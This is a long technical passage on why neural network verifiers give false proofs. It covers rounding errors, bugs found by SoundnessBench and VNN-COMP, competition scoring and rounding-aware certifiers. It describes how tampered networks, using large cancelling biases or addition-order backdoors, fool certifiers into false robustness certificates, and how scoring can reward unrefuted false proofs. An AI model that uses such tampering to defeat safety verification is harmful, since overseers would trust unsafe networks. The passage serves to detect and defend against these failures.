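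The search could have missed some, but most of these pictures passed the check comfortably, and the rounding errors were tiny. Voráček and Hein had expected this, arguing that networks trained to have small Lipschitz constants would not magnify rounding errors much.

That expectation fails if somebody has altered the network. The large bias that Murray added to the last hidden layer of the MNIST network, and cancelled in the output layer, does not affect L, because L limits the difference between two margins and a constant added to both drops out. But rounding error depends on the size of the numbers themselves. Near one million, neighbouring float32 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so a neuron that should output 1,000,001.23 outputs 1,000,001.25, and subtracting the million later leaves 1.25 instead of 1.23.

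The same change had a larger effect on the other two networks.

| Network | Added bias | Radius | Certified test pictures refuted | Share of certified pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 million | 0.3 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 3 million | 0.25 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 million | 0.141 | 370 | 7.9% |

These are minimum figures, because the search may have missed counterexamples. The last two networks each lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. In every refuted case, both pictures are valid 8-bit images, so restricting certificates to real image files would not have prevented the errors. The certifier cannot distinguish the altered networks from the originals, because it uses only the margins and Lipschitz constants, which are almost unchanged. Murray's corrected check certifies none of the altered networks' pictures at these radii.

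## Bugs in verifier code and how they are found

Programmers usually find a bug when somebody notices a wrong output. This often fails for verifiers because nobody knows the right output for the hardest queries. If one tool reports a proof and no other tool can prove the property or find a counterexample, there is nothing to check the answer against. A bug can therefore go unnoticed for years, and it may even improve the tool's ranking.

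### A perfect score on vision transformers

In 2023, the α,β-CROWN team contributed a benchmark of 200 robustness queries to VNN-COMP, the annual neural network verification competition. The queries were about two small vision transformers, image classifiers that use the same basic architecture as large language models. To make the benchmark hard, the team removed every image for which an adversarial attack found a counterexample or which basic bound propagation could certify.

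One entrant was Marabou, a complete verifier developed mainly at Stanford and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. It reported a proof for every query. According to *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024), no participant could find a counterexample to any query, and Marabou's result later turned out to be unsound.

*The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports that Marabou first computed bounds for the neurons and then passed the remaining problem to Gurobi, which can return "Infeasible" on queries where a counterexample should exist. A verifier treats that result as proof that there is no counterexample. Zombori and colleagues had provoked the same kind of failure with specially built networks, but these transformers were ordinary trained ones. Transformers multiply computed quantities by one another,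 and Marabou's developers suspect a fault in how their program interacts with the part of Gurobi that handles such products, though they had not found the exact cause.

Something similar happened on the same benchmark in 2026. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 queries, while the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, reported 123 and Vibecheck 111. Nobody produced a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. ACT was much weaker elsewhere in the results that Ladner and colleagues report. For example, it settled 49 of 200 queries about CIFAR-100 image classifiers, where α,β-CROWN settled 160. ACT's developers may still have found a better way to handle transformers. The α,β-CROWN team now warns that the transformer benchmark may fail to expose unsound verifiers, because the filter removed nearly every query with a counterexample.

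### Where the mistakes are

Some bugs are errors in the bounds for one type of layer. An average-pooling layer slides a window over an image and outputs the mean of the values under it. The "stride" is how far the window moves each time. A window three pixels wide that moves three pixels at a time covers each pixel at most once, but if it moves one pixel at a time, most pixels fall in several windows, and changing one of them changes several outputs. PyTorch makes the stride equal to the window size by default, and the code in auto_LiRPA, a library for computing bounds, was written as if the two were always equal. When they were not, the library returned wrong bounds without warning. Both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT relied on this library.

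Marabou's failure on the transformers was a different kind of bug because it arose in the interface between the verifier and a third-party solver. Even if the verifier's developers test their own code thoroughly, they still depend on the meaning of the solver's "Infeasible" result.

A third source of error is the files that describe the network and the property. If a verifier misreads the property, it can prove the wrong one even if every later step is correct. This mistake is easy to make. In ACAS Xu, for example, the advisory is the output with the lowest score, whereas image classifiers pick the highest. Until recently, the competition's property format, VNN-LIB, had no well-defined syntax and no standard parser. Each team wrote its own parser, and Ladner and colleagues report subtle differences in what the tools accepted. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar, strict typing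 and ready-made parsers for several programming languages. Most tools could read most of the new files, and used the old format when they encountered anything they could not handle.

Bugs in how a verifier writes its answer are less dangerous but can hurt its competition score just as much. In 2024, NeuralSAT finished last in the main track with a score of zero. Brix and colleagues later noted that it and another tool, CORA, had lost points on queries they had answered correctly, because their output did not match the expected format.

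### Comparing verifiers with one another

One way to look for bugs is to give several verifiers the same query and see whether they disagree. If one reports "sat" and another "unsat", at least one of them is wrong, and running the network on the counterexample usually shows which. Xie and Zhang automated this in *DeepGalaxy* (2022). Their program generates many new queries by making small changes to the network or the property in existing ones. They tested the verifiers Marabou, ERAN and Neurify and found five previously unknown bugs.

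When two verifiers disagree, the cause is hard to find in a network with thousands of neurons. *DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) simplifies part of the network, runs the faulty verifier and a trusted one again, and keeps the change if they still disagree. Otherwise, it undoes the change and tries another. The result is a small network on which the bug still occurs. For four verifiers that had given wrong answers in the 2021 competition, the tool shrank some of the failing queries by as much as 99%. Zhou and colleagues point out that it helps only after somebody has found a query that triggers the bug.

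Comparing verifiers' answers cannot reveal a bug where only one tool gives an answer, as on much of the transformer benchmark. It also assumes that different verifiers make different mistakes, but many of them share code. A comparison between α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT could easily have missed the pooling bug, because both got their bounds from auto_LiRPA. In 2026, a third entrant, SuperSimple, was built on the same library. Four of the thirteen tools that year also listed a Gurobi licence as a requirement without marking it optional. If Gurobi wrongly reports a problem as infeasible, several verifiers may agree on the same false proof.

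### Planting counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues instead built queries whose answers the tester already knows. Most verifiers run a quick adversarial attack before they try to prove anything. If the attack succeeds, the verifier prints "sat" and stops without running the code that computes proofs. The query therefore needs a real counterexample that is too hard for the attack to find, so that the verifier goes on to attempt a proof.

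The researchers train such networks from scratch on random data. For each chosen input x with true label y, they pick a random point inside the region around x and a wrong label t for it. Every coordinate of this point differs from x by at least 98% of the radius, so it lies close to a corner of the region. They then train the network to minimize the sum of two losses:

L = L_plant + L_adv.

L_plant makes the planted point a counterexample. It is the average, over all the planted points, of

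max{0, f_y − f_t + λ},

where f_y and f_t are the scores of the true label and the planted one, and λ is 0.01. This loss reaches zero once the planted label leads by 0.01, so training has no reason to increase the lead further. An ordinary training loss would keep pushing the scores apart, which makes the counterexample easier for an attack to find.

L_adv makes the network robust everywhere else. In each round of training, an attack searches for a harmful change δ to each input, and the network learns to give x + δ the correct label. The two goals conflict, and with the standard method a correction for the newest attack tended to undo earlier corrections. The researchers therefore keep the changes from the last 300 rounds and train on all of them:

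L_adv = average over all inputs x and stored changes δ of CE(f(x + δ), y),

where CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, which is small when the network is confident in the right label.

Both modifications help keep the planted points hidden. The researchers trained four versions of one architecture with five random seeds each and counted how many of ten planted points stayed hidden. None stayed hidden when they stored only the latest changes or those from the last ten rounds. When they stored changes from the last 300 rounds, an average of 5.8 to 10 points stayed hidden, depending on the version. Replacing the capped loss with the ordinary one reduced the average to between 0 and 1.2.

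The finished benchmark has 26 networks of nine designs, including convolutional networks, fully connected ones and small vision transformers. Each input has only 10 to 75 numbers. For every network, the researchers planted ten counterexamples and tried to find them with much stronger attacks than verifiers normally use, including one with 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps. They discarded every query for which an attack succeeded, leaving 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples. The benchmark also includes 260 ordinary queries without planted counterexamples, so a developer cannot assume that every "unsat" is wrong.

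The hidden counterexamples sit in very small pockets. In one of the pooling networks, which has 25 inputs and a radius of 0.5, the average distance from a planted point to the nearest correctly classified input was about 0.00026. A cube extending that far in every direction would fill about one part in 10^82 of the input region, so random testing would almost certainly miss it. The planted label's lead is far larger than the rounding errors expected in such small networks. If a verifier reports one of these queries as proved, rounding in the deployed network is therefore unlikely to explain the error.

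### The bugs that SoundnessBench exposed

Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers with a limit of 100 seconds per query. They ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT in two modes, one that splits the problem by neuron and one that splits the input region, and Marabou in its 2023 and 2024 versions. Three of the four verifiers reported false statements as proved. The table converts the paper's percentages into numbers of queries.

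| Verifier | Type of network | Queries with a hidden counterexample | Reported as proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | Average pooling | 20 | 10 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | Average pooling | 20 | 7 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | Average pooling | 20 | 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | Average pooling | 20 | 4 |
| Marabou 2023 | Tanh activation | 18 | 10 |
| Marabou 2023 | Vision transformer | 20 | 19 |

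The researchers traced the pooling errors to the wrong assumption in auto_LiRPA. They sent their test cases to its developers, who corrected the library, and both verifiers received the fix. α,β-CROWN had this bug even though it had won the competition in 2024. Marabou's result on the transformers confirmed that its perfect score in 2023 was not due to a quirk of one benchmark. The 2024 version produced no false proofs in this test, but it no longer supported transformers.

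No verifier gave a false proof on the remaining networks, and PyRAT and Marabou 2024 gave none on any network. The absence of false proofs is weak evidence of soundness when a verifier also fails to prove ordinary queries about the same kind of network. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT proved none of the ordinary transformer queries, so their lack of false proofs on the planted ones is almost no evidence that their transformer code is correct. PyRAT similarly proved none of the ordinary queries about pooling networks. The result is more informative for fully connected networks, where α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT proved between 45% and 85% of the ordinary queries and none of the planted ones.

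An appendix to the paper shows roughly how large a bug must be for the benchmark to reveal it. The researchers deliberately added errors to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, then tested them on four convolutional networks. In one experiment, they shrank the radius and all the intermediate bounds by a chosen fraction. The altered verifiers gave no false proof on any of the networks until the fraction reached 26%, and on one network it had to reach 48%. These are large errors, since shrinking the radius by 3% is enough to exclude the planted point. Smaller reductions produced no false proofs because the bounds were still too loose for the verifiers to complete a proof within the time limit.

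In the other experiment, the damaged verifier randomly threw away a fraction β of the new subproblems created at each step of branch and bound. The first false proofs appeared when β was between 0.38 and 0.45. A simple calculation suggests why the threshold is so high. Each split turns one subproblem into two, so if the verifier discards a fraction β of them, the number left is multiplied by

2(1 − β)

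at every step. This is below 1 only if β is more than one half. For smaller values, the number of open subproblems keeps growing unless the verifier also settles some of them properly. A bug that skipped one subproblem in ten would invalidate every proof that depended on the search, but these four networks would probably not reveal it.

Verifiers can also eventually find the hidden counterexamples. The 2026 competition included a newer version of the benchmark, with two larger networks and 60 queries. α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples for 45 of the queries and Vibecheck for 39. These numbers are not directly comparable with the original results because the queries differ, but once a verifier finds the counterexample, the query no longer tests its proofs. Zhou and colleagues had anticipated this and recommend retraining the networks against each new attack that verifiers adopt.

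### Queries made from logic formulas

The SAT ReLU benchmark, which Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester contributed to the competition, provides problems with known answers without any training. It starts from random logical formulas, each with between 2 and 100 true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". A formula is satisfiable if some choice of values makes every clause true. Manino generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas and turned each into a network with one hidden layer.

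A clause is easy to express with a ReLU. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then

ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

is 1 when "a or b or not c" is false, and 0 otherwise. Subtracting one such term per clause from 1 gives an output that reaches 1 only if every clause holds. The verifier may choose any input between 0 and 1, so a second output rises above zero whenever an input is neither exactly 0 nor exactly 1. A counterexample must bring the first output up to 1 and keep the second from exceeding 0. It exists only if the formula is satisfiable, so the correct answer to every query is known.

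This benchmark tests whether a verifier wrongly claims a proof for a satisfiable formula or a counterexample for an unsatisfiable one. But it covers only fully connected ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, so it could not have revealed the bugs in pooling layers or transformers. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues recorded 14 incorrect results for SuperSimple on these 100 queries, one for CORA, and 42 for Agate, whose output code was broken. Four tools answered all 100 correctly.

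### Comparing bounds with sampled inputs

All these tests take place before anyone uses the verifier, on queries chosen by the tester. ACT also includes a check that runs on the user's own query. As Ladner and colleagues describe it, the check runs the network on inputs sampled from the region and compares each neuron's value with the bounds the verifier computed. If any value lies outside its bounds, the bounds are wrong. The check doesn't require a second verifier or a known answer to the query. It also shows the layer where the error first appears, which makes the bug easier to find.

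For example, in the two-pixel network from the first section, each hidden neuron can output at most 0.2 when ε = 0.1 around (0.5, 0.5). If a bug makes the verifier compute this limit as 0.15, an input such as (0.6, 0.4) exposes the mistake because the first neuron outputs 0.2. About one in 32 random inputs from this region will push that neuron above 0.15, so a hundred samples will very likely reveal the bug.

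Random sampling works much less well when there are many inputs. For example, a neuron might add up all 784 pixels of an MNIST image, each of which can change by up to ε. The sum can rise by as much as 784ε, but only if every pixel rises by the full amount. In a random sample, increases and decreases mostly cancel, and the standard deviation of the sum is about 16ε. If a bug set the upper bound at 100ε, nearly eight times too low, fewer than one sample in a billion would exceed it. For this neuron, the program could instead test the input where every pixel is at its maximum. But for neurons deeper in the network, finding the worst input can be as hard as the verification problem itself.

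A check of this kind would have had a good chance of catching the pooling bug, provided the wrong limits were clearly too narrow. It cannot detect that a verifier skipped a subproblem, because the bounds the verifier did compute may all be correct. It also cannot detect a misread property file or a solver that wrongly returns "Infeasible". ACT has this safeguard, but its 200 proofs on the transformer benchmark could therefore still be wrong.

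### How the competition scores wrong answers

VNN-COMP has become the field's main public test of soundness, although its primary purpose is to compare speed and scale. A tool receives 10 points for each correct answer, whether "sat" or "unsat", loses 150 for each incorrect one, and scores zero for a timeout or "unknown". When two tools disagree, the one that reports a counterexample must supply it for the organizers to run. If the property fails on that input, any tool that answered "unsat" is wrong. If the tool cannot supply a valid counterexample, it receives the penalty itself.

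One wrong answer cancels fifteen right ones, which should discourage guessing. But a false "unsat" costs nothing unless somebody refutes it. Let q be the probability that an answer of "unsat" is false and that some other tool also finds a counterexample. The expected score for giving that answer is

10(1 − q) − 150q = 10 − 160q,

which is positive as long as q is below 1/16. On a benchmark where counterexamples are almost impossible to find, q is close to zero even for a very unreliable verifier, and always answering "unsat" is the best strategy.

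In the 2026 results, for example, SobolBox competed on a benchmark of 21 queries about image generators, although its developer describes its "unsat" answers as unsound. The organizers credited it with nine proofs, one more than any other tool. It lost the benchmark only because two of its other answers were wrong.

The way the organizers combine scores also reduces the penalty for errors. They rescale each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100 and any tool with a negative total gets 0. Once a tool's total is below 0, further errors on that benchmark don't lower its score. On safeNLP, a benchmark of 1,080 queries about sentence classifiers, Agate's total was −97,530 points and NeuralSAT's was −3,270, and both counted as 0.

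The table shows the number of incorrect results in the main track. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) gives two counts for 2025, depending on how strictly the organizers checked counterexamples. A dash means the tool did not compete.

| Tool | 2025, exact check | 2025, tolerance of 10^−6 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
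| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| Agate | – | – | 955 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 |
| Vibecheck, Bright, n2v | – | – | 0 |

These figures are not counts of false proofs, because they omit any false "unsat" that nobody refuted and include invalid or missing counterexamples, which are bugs but do not lead anyone to trust an unsafe network. Most of Agate's 955 errors, and perhaps all of them, come from the bug in its output code, since the organizers accepted none of Agate's counterexamples.

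NeuralSAT's errors rose from 5 to 94, but the reports list the same version of its code for both years. If that listing is accurate, the increase came from the queries or the rules, not from new bugs. Of the 94 errors, 86 were on the safeNLP benchmark, where NeuralSAT received credit for 573 of the 662 queries with counterexamples. The 86 errors would account for nearly all of the remaining 89 queries. They could be false proofs or counterexamples that the organizers rejected under stricter rules introduced in 2026.

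α,β-CROWN's only error was on the new version of SoundnessBench, which its own team had proposed. It settled more of those queries correctly than any other tool, but the penalty put it behind Vibecheck on that benchmark. Vibecheck, which its makers built with an AI coding tool, had no incorrect results in more than 3,000 answers. This does not prove that its code is correct, but AI-written code at least did no worse here than code that people had developed over many years.

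The organizers could detect more false proofs by checking results against the known answers for benchmarks such as SAT ReLU, which Ladner and colleagues still list as an idea for future competitions. Their longer-term goal is to require tools to provide a proof with every "unsat" result.

### When a tolerance decides who is right

The two columns for 2025 differ because of rounding. The organizers discovered that the same counterexample could produce different outputs on different hardware, so an input that violated the property on a tool's machine might not violate it on theirs. Kaulen and colleagues had not noticed this problem in earlier competitions. They therefore published two sets of results, one that required an actual violation and one that also accepted a counterexample that came within 10^−6 of violating the property.

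This tiny allowance added 433 incorrect results. The number of counterexamples credited to each tool stayed the same, while the number of accepted "unsat" answers fell by 433, so all the additional errors were proofs that had counted as correct under the exact check. SobolBox accounted for 382 of them. The tools NNV and nnenum swapped places in the ranking.

Neither set of results is clearly fairer. In the two-pixel network at ε = 0.1499999, the brightnesses can differ by at most 0.2999998, so the smallest margin is 0.0000002, the network is robust, and "unsat" is the right answer. But a rival could submit the input with the smallest margin as a counterexample. A tolerant check would accept it because it comes within 10^−6 of violating the property, even though it does not violate it. A verifier that had given a correct proof would then lose 150 points. A tolerance on the input causes a similar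 problem, because it lets a tool submit a real misclassification from just outside the region.

According to Ladner and colleagues, the underlying difficulty is that a tolerance changes the problem being solved. It relaxes the constraints, so a query that is "unsat" as written can become "sat". One tool may then prove the original property while another refutes the relaxed one. Their answers contradict each other, but in principle both could count as correct.

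The 2026 rules treat inputs and outputs differently. The input must lie inside the stated region exactly. The organizers then run the network on it and compare the output with the property:

| Output of the submitted input | Points for the tool reporting "sat" | Effect on a rival's "unsat" |
|---|---|---|
| Violates the property exactly | 10 | Counts as incorrect |
| Violates it only with a tolerance of 10^−4 | 10 | None |
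| Does not violate it even with the tolerance | −150 | None |

This rule protects correct proofs. In the example above, the rival's input would fall into the middle row, and the verifier that answered "unsat" would keep its points. Tools also can no longer gain by returning an input slightly outside the region. But two contradictory answers can still both earn points, because each tool gets 10 in the middle row.

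The drawback is that some false proofs now go undetected. A verifier may wrongly certify a network that has a counterexample in real arithmetic, and the proof will still be accepted if rounding in the organizers' software moves the output back across the boundary. The borderline inputs that Jia and Rinard constructed are of this type.

Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline verdicts still depend on the implementation. The hardware can also differ. The organizers check each counterexample on the type of cloud machine that the tool's team selected, so they may check two teams' counterexamples to the same query on different processors.

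## Verifiers that bound the rounding error

A verifier must account for rounding in both its own calculations and those of the deployed network. Protecting its own calculations mostly takes careful implementation and computing time. Rounding in the deployed network is harder to handle, because the verifier must bound the error at every input in the region, usually without knowing the order in which the network will add its terms.

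### Rounding outward

Interval arithmetic with outward rounding, described earlier for sums, also works for a network's other operations. To multiply two intervals, the program computes all four products of their limits and keeps the smallest, rounded down, and the largest, rounded up. A ReLU needs no rounding, because it returns either its input or 0.

CPUs can round up or down, but switching between the two is slow. PyRAT switches rounding direction on CPUs, but its GPU version cannot because it relies on PyTorch, which doesn't let programs control rounding.

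*Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, July 2026) presents JET, a verifier that rounds outward on both kinds of chip. JET treats every neuron as an equation, adds the condition that a counterexample exists, and looks for values that satisfy everything. It passes limits backwards through the equations as well as forwards. In the two-pixel network at ε = 0.1, a counterexample needs an "edge" score of at least 0.3. Each hidden neuron outputs at most 0.2, so both must output at least 0.1. That would require x₁ to exceed x₂ and x₂ to exceed x₁, so no counterexample exists. Passing plain intervals forwards could not prove this without splitting the problem.

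If the limits do not settle a query, JET cuts the input region in half, tests the midpoint of each part as a possible counterexample, and repeats. It stops splitting a part once it is narrower than 10^−6, and returns "unknown" if any such part remains.

Tsao and Talbot compared JET with four other verifiers on nine of the SAT ReLU queries, with five minutes for each. They switched off the adversarial attacks that most verifiers run first. On a CPU, α,β-CROWN reported proofs for two networks that have counterexamples, and on a GPU it reported a proof for one of them. PyRAT's GPU version made both mistakes. Its CPU version made none, but it settled only one query within the time limit.

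Tsao and Talbot blame rounding for the false proofs. That is plausible because a counterexample in this benchmark has to bring an output to exactly 1, so even a tiny error in a bound can exclude it. But they did not repeat the runs in higher precision, which would have helped to rule out ordinary bugs. JET gave no wrong answers, but it settled only two queries, both by finding a counterexample, so the test provides no evidence about whether its proofs are sound.

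### Safe bounds from an ordinary solver

A developer can build outward rounding into a new program, but not into a commercial MILP solver such as Gurobi. In 2004, Arnold Neumaier and Oleg Shcherbina showed how to obtain a guaranteed bound from such a solver without trusting its arithmetic. When a solver minimizes a linear function, it also computes a multiplier for each constraint, which measures how much that constraint contributes to the minimum. Any non-negative multipliers yield a valid lower bound, even if they are badly rounded. The verifier can therefore recompute the bound from the multipliers with outward rounding, instead of using the solver's minimum.

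Take the linear bounds for the two-pixel network at ε = 0.1. The margin is 0.3 − h₁ − h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of the hidden neurons, and z = x₁ − x₂. The constraints are

0.5z + 0.1 − h₁ ≥ 0 and −0.5z + 0.1 − h₂ ≥ 0.

The ideal multipliers are 1 and 1. Suppose the solver returns 1 and 0.999 instead. The verifier multiplies each constraint by its multiplier and subtracts both from the margin. The constraints are never negative, so the result is at most the margin:

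margin ≥ 0.1001 − 0.001h₂ − 0.0005z.

Neither h₂ nor z can exceed 0.2, so the margin is at least 0.0998. The true minimum is 0.1, so the solver's error has made the bound slightly weaker but still correct.

The same method can check a report of "infeasible". The multipliers should then combine the constraints into one inequality that no point within the variables' limits satisfies, and the verifier can confirm this with outward rounding.

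If the problem has whole-number variables, the verifier has to repeat the check for every subproblem at which the solver stopped searching. The multipliers must also refer to the original constraints rather than the simplified ones. In the attack by Zombori and colleagues, the error often occurred while the program was simplifying the problem, so a safe bound for the simplified problem would still have been wrong for the network.

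These corrected bounds apply to the network computed in real arithmetic. FMIPVerify, which Shifu Yang and colleagues presented in 2024, also uses MILP but allows for rounding in the deployed network. They tested it on images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels, with networks that, according to Murray, were about a tenth the size of the ones he used.

### Error terms for the deployed network

If an interval verifier repeats the deployed network's calculation in the same format and order, outward rounding covers the network's rounding error as well as the verifier's. Linear bound propagation instead replaces neurons with linear expressions and cancels terms algebraically. In the two-pixel network, z cancels out of the final bound, so the bound doesn't account for any error in the deployed network's computation of z.

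The verifier therefore has to add these errors explicitly. A method that Antoine Miné published in 2004 replaces the result r of each operation with the interval

r ± (u|r| + v),

where u is the unit roundoff and v is the smallest positive number in the format. The term v covers results so close to zero that the relative error bound no longer holds. ERAN, a set of verifiers from ETH Zürich, includes several that account for rounding in the deployed network: DeepZ, DeepPoly, and GPUPoly, which is DeepPoly rewritten for GPUs.

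GPUPoly uses a simplified version. It moves the limits for each product outward by one representable number, then adds the products with outward rounding. It makes no separate allowance for the network's additions, but its developers claim that its certificates hold for any order of addition. Murray accepts this claim for his comparison. Szász and colleagues dispute the ERAN manual's claim of soundness. They also prove that Miné's error terms, like outward rounding, can miss the result of adding in a different order. DeepZ and DeepPoly were among the verifiers that failed to detect their hardest attack based on the order of addition.

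GPUPoly's rule can fail on a float64 sum of eleven products, where one product is 2^53 and the other ten are 1. If the verifier adds the ones first, they come to almost exactly 10, even after it has lowered each of them slightly. It then adds the lowered large product, 2^53 − 1, and rounds down to get a lower limit of 2^53 + 8. A deployed network that starts with 2^53 loses every 1 to absorption and returns 2^53, which is below that limit. Lowering the large product by one step makes up for a few lost terms, but not for ten.

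### A bound that holds in every order

Classical error analysis gives a bound that does not depend on the order of addition. In a sum of k terms, each term passes through at most k − 1 additions, however the machine groups them. Each addition multiplies the running total, and therefore every term already in it, by a factor between 1 − u and 1 + u. The error of the whole sum is therefore limited by

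|computed − exact| ≤ γ(|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |x_k|), with γ = (1 + u)^(k−1) − 1.

For a neuron with n inputs, each product is also rounded once, so the exponent becomes n.

The float32 sum 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 has two additions, so γ is about 2^−23, and the absolute values add up to 2^25 + 1. Their product, the error bound, is just over 4, while the actual error is at most 1. A verifier using this bound places the result between about −3 and 5, whatever the order of the additions. Outward rounding in float32 gave the narrower limits 0 and 2, but these are guaranteed only for the order as written.

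The gap is much larger for the 32-term sum from the section on hardware and software, where only an unusual grouping of the terms revealed the backdoor. Outward rounding gave the true value, 1, as both the lower and upper limit, and these limits were wrong for that grouping. The order-independent bound allows an error of about 124 on either side of 1, so a verifier using it could not certify the network by mistake.

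This answers the objection about unknown order, as long as the deployed network adds up the same products in the assumed format. Some libraries compute the neuron differently. In the earlier Winograd example, the weights were 1, 0, 0 and the inputs 1, 0, 2^25. The only non-zero product is 1, so the classical bound permits an error of about 0.0000002. Winograd convolution returned 0 instead of 1, an error more than five million times larger. The theorem does not apply to Winograd convolution, which adds up different products, so a verifier would need a separate bound for it.

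In February 2026, Szász announced two verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, based on an algorithm that accounts for the order of addition. He described them as the only verifiers that could bound the errors that his group's backdoors rely on, but the work was still in preparation and his slides gave neither the algorithm nor any results. The classical bound also covers those errors, so the new algorithm's value will depend on how much tighter its bounds are than the classical ones.

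### Murray's corrected Lipschitz check

Murray used the order-independent bound to repair Lipschitz certification, in which the uncorrected check had produced false certificates. His corrected check certifies an input x at radius ε if, for every competing label,

m̂(x) − Lε − (E_x + E_ball) > 0.

Here m̂(x) is the margin the deployed network computes and L is the Lipschitz constant of the exact margin. E_x bounds the rounding error in the margin at x, and E_ball bounds it at every input within ε of x.

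The check needs two error bounds because the Lipschitz constant applies only to exact margins. The exact margin at x can be lower than the computed one by at most E_x. Between x and a nearby input x′, the exact margin can fall by at most Lε. The computed margin at x′ can be lower than the exact one by at most E_ball. If the computed margin at x is greater than E_x + Lε + E_ball, the deployed network gives x′ the same label as x.

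To find these error bounds, the certifier works through the network and keeps two numbers for each layer. The number r limits the length of the layer's exact output vector, and D limits the distance between the exact and computed outputs. For ReLU networks in float32, leaving out some tiny terms that the certifier includes, they follow

r_new = ‖W‖ r + ‖b‖

D_new = ‖W‖ D + (n + 1)u ‖|W|‖ r + u‖b‖.

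W and b are the layer's weights and biases, n is its number of inputs, ‖W‖ is the spectral norm of W, and |W| is W with every minus sign removed. The calculation starts with r = ‖x‖ + ε and D = 0. The first term of D_new is the old error, which the layer can magnify, and the other two are new rounding errors. At the last layer, the certifier uses a similar formula for the difference between two scores.

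None of this holds if a number overflows to infinity. Before computing D for a layer, the certifier uses the previous layer's r and D to bound how large values could get anywhere in the region. If they could exceed the largest number in the format, it does not certify.

In the two-pixel network at (0.5, 0.5), the margin is 0.3 and L is about 2.83. At ε = 0.1, the original check passes by about 0.017. In float32, the two error bounds add up to about 0.0000016, so the corrected check also passes. If an attacker adds a million to both hidden neurons and subtracts two million from the "edge" score, L does not change, but r rises to more than a million. The error bounds then add up to about 1.2, four times the margin, so the corrected check fails at every radius.

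The certifier avoids its own rounding error by computing everything in exact fractions except the spectral norm, which requires large matrix products. The square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries is a simple upper limit on that norm, but on these networks it is 4 to 16 times too high for each hidden layer. To tighten it, the certifier multiplies the matrix by its transpose, which squares the spectral norm, then applies the simple limit to the product and takes the square root. Each repetition tightens the limit further. With exact fractions, this takes tens of hours for the CIFAR-10 network. Murray runs the products in float64 and adds a proved bound on their rounding error, which reduces the time to 19.5 seconds.

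### Tightening the bound by measurement

The limits r and D assume that every layer stretches its input as much as it can, so they are often far larger than the actual values. Before deployment, a user can replace part of this worst-case assumption with measurements.

The certifier runs the float32 network and a float64 copy on the same picture and measures how far apart their outputs are at the last hidden layer. It then adds the tiny worst-case error of the float64 copy. The total is a valid and usually much smaller value of D at x.

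The certifier can't measure every input in the region this way, but it can tighten E_ball as well using only the float64 run at x. That run gives the actual length of each layer's output at x, and the Lipschitz constant of the layers up to that point limits how much longer the output can become within ε. The certifier uses the resulting length bounds in place of r in the formula for D.

### The cost in certified pictures and time

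Murray measured verified accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies. The table compares his certifier with GPUPoly on five networks. One of the two EMNIST networks sorts handwritten characters into 62 classes, and the other sorts them into 47.

| Network | Murray, rounding ignored | Murray, float32, worst case | Murray, float32, measured | GPUPoly, rounding ignored | GPUPoly, float32 |
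|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% | 74.46% | 52.13% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.69% |

Murray's correction reduces verified accuracy only slightly on most of these networks. The exception is CIFAR-10, which loses more than half of its verified accuracy in the worst-case mode and about a quarter after measurement. The 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers but loses less than one percentage point, so network size doesn't explain the difference. CIFAR-10 images have many more pixel values, so the vectors that represent them are longer, and rounding errors grow with that length. The radius for CIFAR-10 is also smaller, which reduces the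 Lipschitz allowance Lε. On average, the rounding allowance was slightly larger than Lε for CIFAR-10, but only 8% of Lε for the EMNIST network.

The comparison with GPUPoly needs some care. The original float32 version verified almost nothing on four of the five networks, partly because its own calculations ran in float32. Murray modified it to calculate in float64 and to allow for float32 rounding in the network's products, but not fully in its additions. The modified program therefore isn't sound for float32, and a sound version would probably certify fewer pictures. GPUPoly also had an easier task. It measures distance by the largest change to any one pixel value, and Murray gave it a box that fits inside his own certified region.

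However, all five networks had been trained for Lipschitz certification, which favours Murray's method. Conventional training does nothing to keep the spectral norms small, so his check may certify very little on networks trained that way. The results show that GPUPoly's treatment of rounding hurts its performance on the five networks tested, but they do not show which verifier is better in general.

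Murray's certifier took 2 to 16 milliseconds per picture on a laptop's CPU, after a one-off calculation of 5 to 91 seconds for each network. The modified GPUPoly took 92 to 547 milliseconds per picture on a data-centre GPU. On MNIST, Murray's certifier took 1.95 milliseconds in its worst-case mode and 5.30 with measurements, while GPUPoly took 92.

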